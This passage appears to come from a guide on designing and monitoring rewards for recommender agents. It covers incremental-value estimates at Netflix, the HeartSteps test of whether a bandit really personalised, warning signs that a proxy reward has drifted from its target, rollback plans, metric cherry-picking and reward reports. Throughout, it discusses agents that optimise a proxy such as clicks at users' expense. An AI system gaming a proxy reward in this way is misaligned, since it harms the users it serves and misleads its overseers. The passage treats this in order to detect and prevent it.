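Suppose an agent rewarded for clicks always shows A in the two-video app. A receives 0.30 clicks per user, but without A the app would show B and still get 0.20, so A's incremental value is only 0.10 clicks. In satisfied clicks, A's incremental value is −0.04, because removing A raises the total from 0.12 to 0.16. The team should therefore calculate incremental value on its north-star metric as well as on the reward.

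Netflix makes the estimate from random showings in its logs. It simulates a policy with the item removed and compares it with the current policy by reweighting the logs with the self-normalised method described earlier. For a system with several stages, Guo and colleagues multiply how much an item adds when it is eligible for a user by how often it is eligible. A niche row of titles that adds 0.05 plays per eligible user and is eligible for 10% of users contributes 0.005 plays per user overall. A broad row that adds only 0.01 plays per eligible user but is eligible for 90% of users contributes 0.009.

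The researchers compared their estimates with 11 A/B tests in which Netflix removed rows from the home page. The estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in the measured losses. This strongly supports using them to compare rows, although there were only 11 tests and they measured engagement. The method needs enough random showings, and it can't predict how tastes or the catalogue would change over a year.

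Netflix also tracks these estimates over time. In one case, a title's incrementality suddenly dropped while similar titles stayed stable. Engineers found that the system had been assigning some of the title's positive labels incorrectly. They might have mistaken an ordinary fall in views for fading interest.

### Check whether the system really personalised

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* estimates that Netflix would lose 12% of engagement if it recommended by popularity, and 4% if it used an older form of personalisation. Those figures come from a model of viewers' choices and describe the whole service, so they don't show that a particular agent has learned anything about an individual user.

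An agent can appear, by chance, to have learned how a particular user responds. Its forecasts build on the same accumulating data, so a few good outcomes early on can keep the forecasts high for weeks. *Did we personalize?*, by Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), presents a way to test for this, using data from HeartSteps, a trial of a mobile app for people with high blood pressure. Five times a day, the app's agent decided whether to send a suggestion to be active. Its reward depended on the number of steps the user took in the next 30 minutes, and it learned separately for each of 91 users.

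The researchers scored each person by the share of days on which the agent predicted that a suggestion would help. A score near 0.5 means that the agent kept changing its prediction. Of the 63 people with enough data, 18 had scores of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, which looks like successful personalisation.

To see how often this would happen by chance, they proceeded in three steps:

1. Fit a model of each person's step counts.
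2. Set the effect of suggestions in that model to zero, so that there is nothing to personalise.
3. Rerun the agent 500 times for each person, with new random choices, and score every run.

In about 20% of the simulated trials, at least 18 people looked personalised, so the total of 18 in the real trial could easily be luck. Of those 18 people, 17 had scores of at least 0.9, more than in any simulated trial, and one had a score of at most 0.1, fewer than in any simulated trial. The agent had probably learned that suggestions help many people, but there was no good evidence that it had found people whom suggestions don't help. When Ghosh and colleagues checked the 18 individually, 13 had scores that chance would rarely produce.

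They also tested whether the agent had learned to respond to three features of a person's situation:

| Feature | People who looked personalised | Compared with simulated trials |
|---|---|---|
| How much the person's recent activity varied | 39 of 60 | More than in any |
| Whether the person was at home or work | 7 of 12 | More than in any |
| How much the person used the app | 4 of 43 | Consistent with chance |

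The design team had expected app use to matter, so this result gave them a reason to redefine or drop the feature. The analysis is exploratory and assumes that the model of step counts is right. The method also detects only whether an agent learned to pursue its reward, not whether the reward is a good one, so an agent that correctly learned which users are drawn to stories about celebrity feuds would pass.

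A recommender team can apply the same idea by simulating users who all respond alike, retraining the agent, and counting how many users seem to have distinctive tastes. Retraining is practical for a bandit with a few settings, but it takes a lot of computation for an agent that chooses among millions of videos. For a large system, the team could give a small random group recommendations meant for other users. If that group does just as well as users who get their own recommendations, personalization isn't adding much.

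### Watch for the proxy and the target coming apart

Gazi and colleagues describe reinforcement learning in practice as a repeated cycle of running an agent, analysing its data offline, and redesigning it for the next deployment. A reward needs the same treatment because users, creators and the catalogue all change. These are signs that it no longer serves its target:

- Several launches in a row raise the reward, while the north-star metric stays flat or the holdout group catches up.
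- Most of the gain comes from one kind of item, one group of users or one action that is easy to fake.
- The survey model's predictions rise faster than actual survey answers.
- Complaints, requests for less of a theme, or account closures rise along with the reward.

A team should also re-estimate how the proxy relates to the target regularly, such as every three months and after every change to the reward. If an extra minute of viewing raised retention by 0.2 points in last year's experiments but only 0.05 points in this year's, the proxy has lost three quarters of its value, even if viewing and retention still correlate across users.

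The launch plan should state the conditions for rollback, because a team that has just seen a gain will find reasons to wait. For example, the team might plan to return everyone to the old reward if satisfaction is credibly more than one point below the holdout group's, or if reports of self-harm content rise by 10% for three days. The satisfaction limit needs a statistical method that allows for repeated checks, because testing ten times at the usual 5% level raises the chance of a false alarm to about 19%. For severe harms, false alarms are usually worth accepting.

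Restoring the old reward formula is not enough to roll back a learning system. The agent may have trained on months of data collected under the new reward, users' tastes may have shifted, and creators may have changed what they make. The team therefore needs to keep a working copy of the old agent, updated with data from its own group of users, and should expect recovery to take time.

### Use several metrics without choosing the flattering one

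Thomas and Uminsky (2022), in *Reliance on Metrics Is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, argue that a single number is always an incomplete proxy, that people game it, and that it tends to favour the short term. They recommend using several metrics, combining them with qualitative accounts, and involving the people a system affects most. Interviews can reveal harms nobody thought to measure, much as OpenAI's testers noticed a problem with GPT-4o that the company's metrics had missed.

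Using more metrics also gives an operator more ways to claim success. If a change does nothing and a team checks 20 independent metrics, there is a 40% chance that at least one shows a statistically significant improvement. Quotes from interviews are even easier to cherry-pick.

The objection holds when any of several metrics can justify a launch, but a team can reserve that role for one metric named in advance. The others can only block the launch or prompt an investigation, and the team reports all of them whatever the results. For interviews, someone outside the launch team should pick participants at random, include people who have quit, and write the summary before seeing the test results. An operator can still choose weak guardrail metrics, so people outside the product team should help choose those too.

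### Keep a record of the reward

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that records what a system optimises, why its designers chose that objective, what effects they expect, and how they will monitor it. The team updates this "living document" as the system and its surroundings change. Documentation written only once, when a model is finished, would miss the feedback that makes a recommender hard to judge.

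For the one-video-a-day app, an entry might read: "On 1 March we replaced clicks with satisfied clicks. We expect clicks to fall by up to a third and next-day returns to rise. If returns have not risen by 1 June, we were wrong about why people leave. We last checked the survey model on 10 February, and it overrates short videos. The head of user research can order a rollback without the product team's approval." Six months later, anyone can compare these expectations with what happened.

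Such a record would also help people outside the company. One analyst had to compare versions of X's code to find out how its weights had changed, and the code included no reasons for the changes. The largest platforms in the EU must already assess the risks of their recommenders, and a history of rewards, predictions and failed launches would be better evidence than a yearly statement of the company's intentions. A company that keeps its own record can still leave out embarrassing results, so an auditor should be able to check the entries against the experiment logs.
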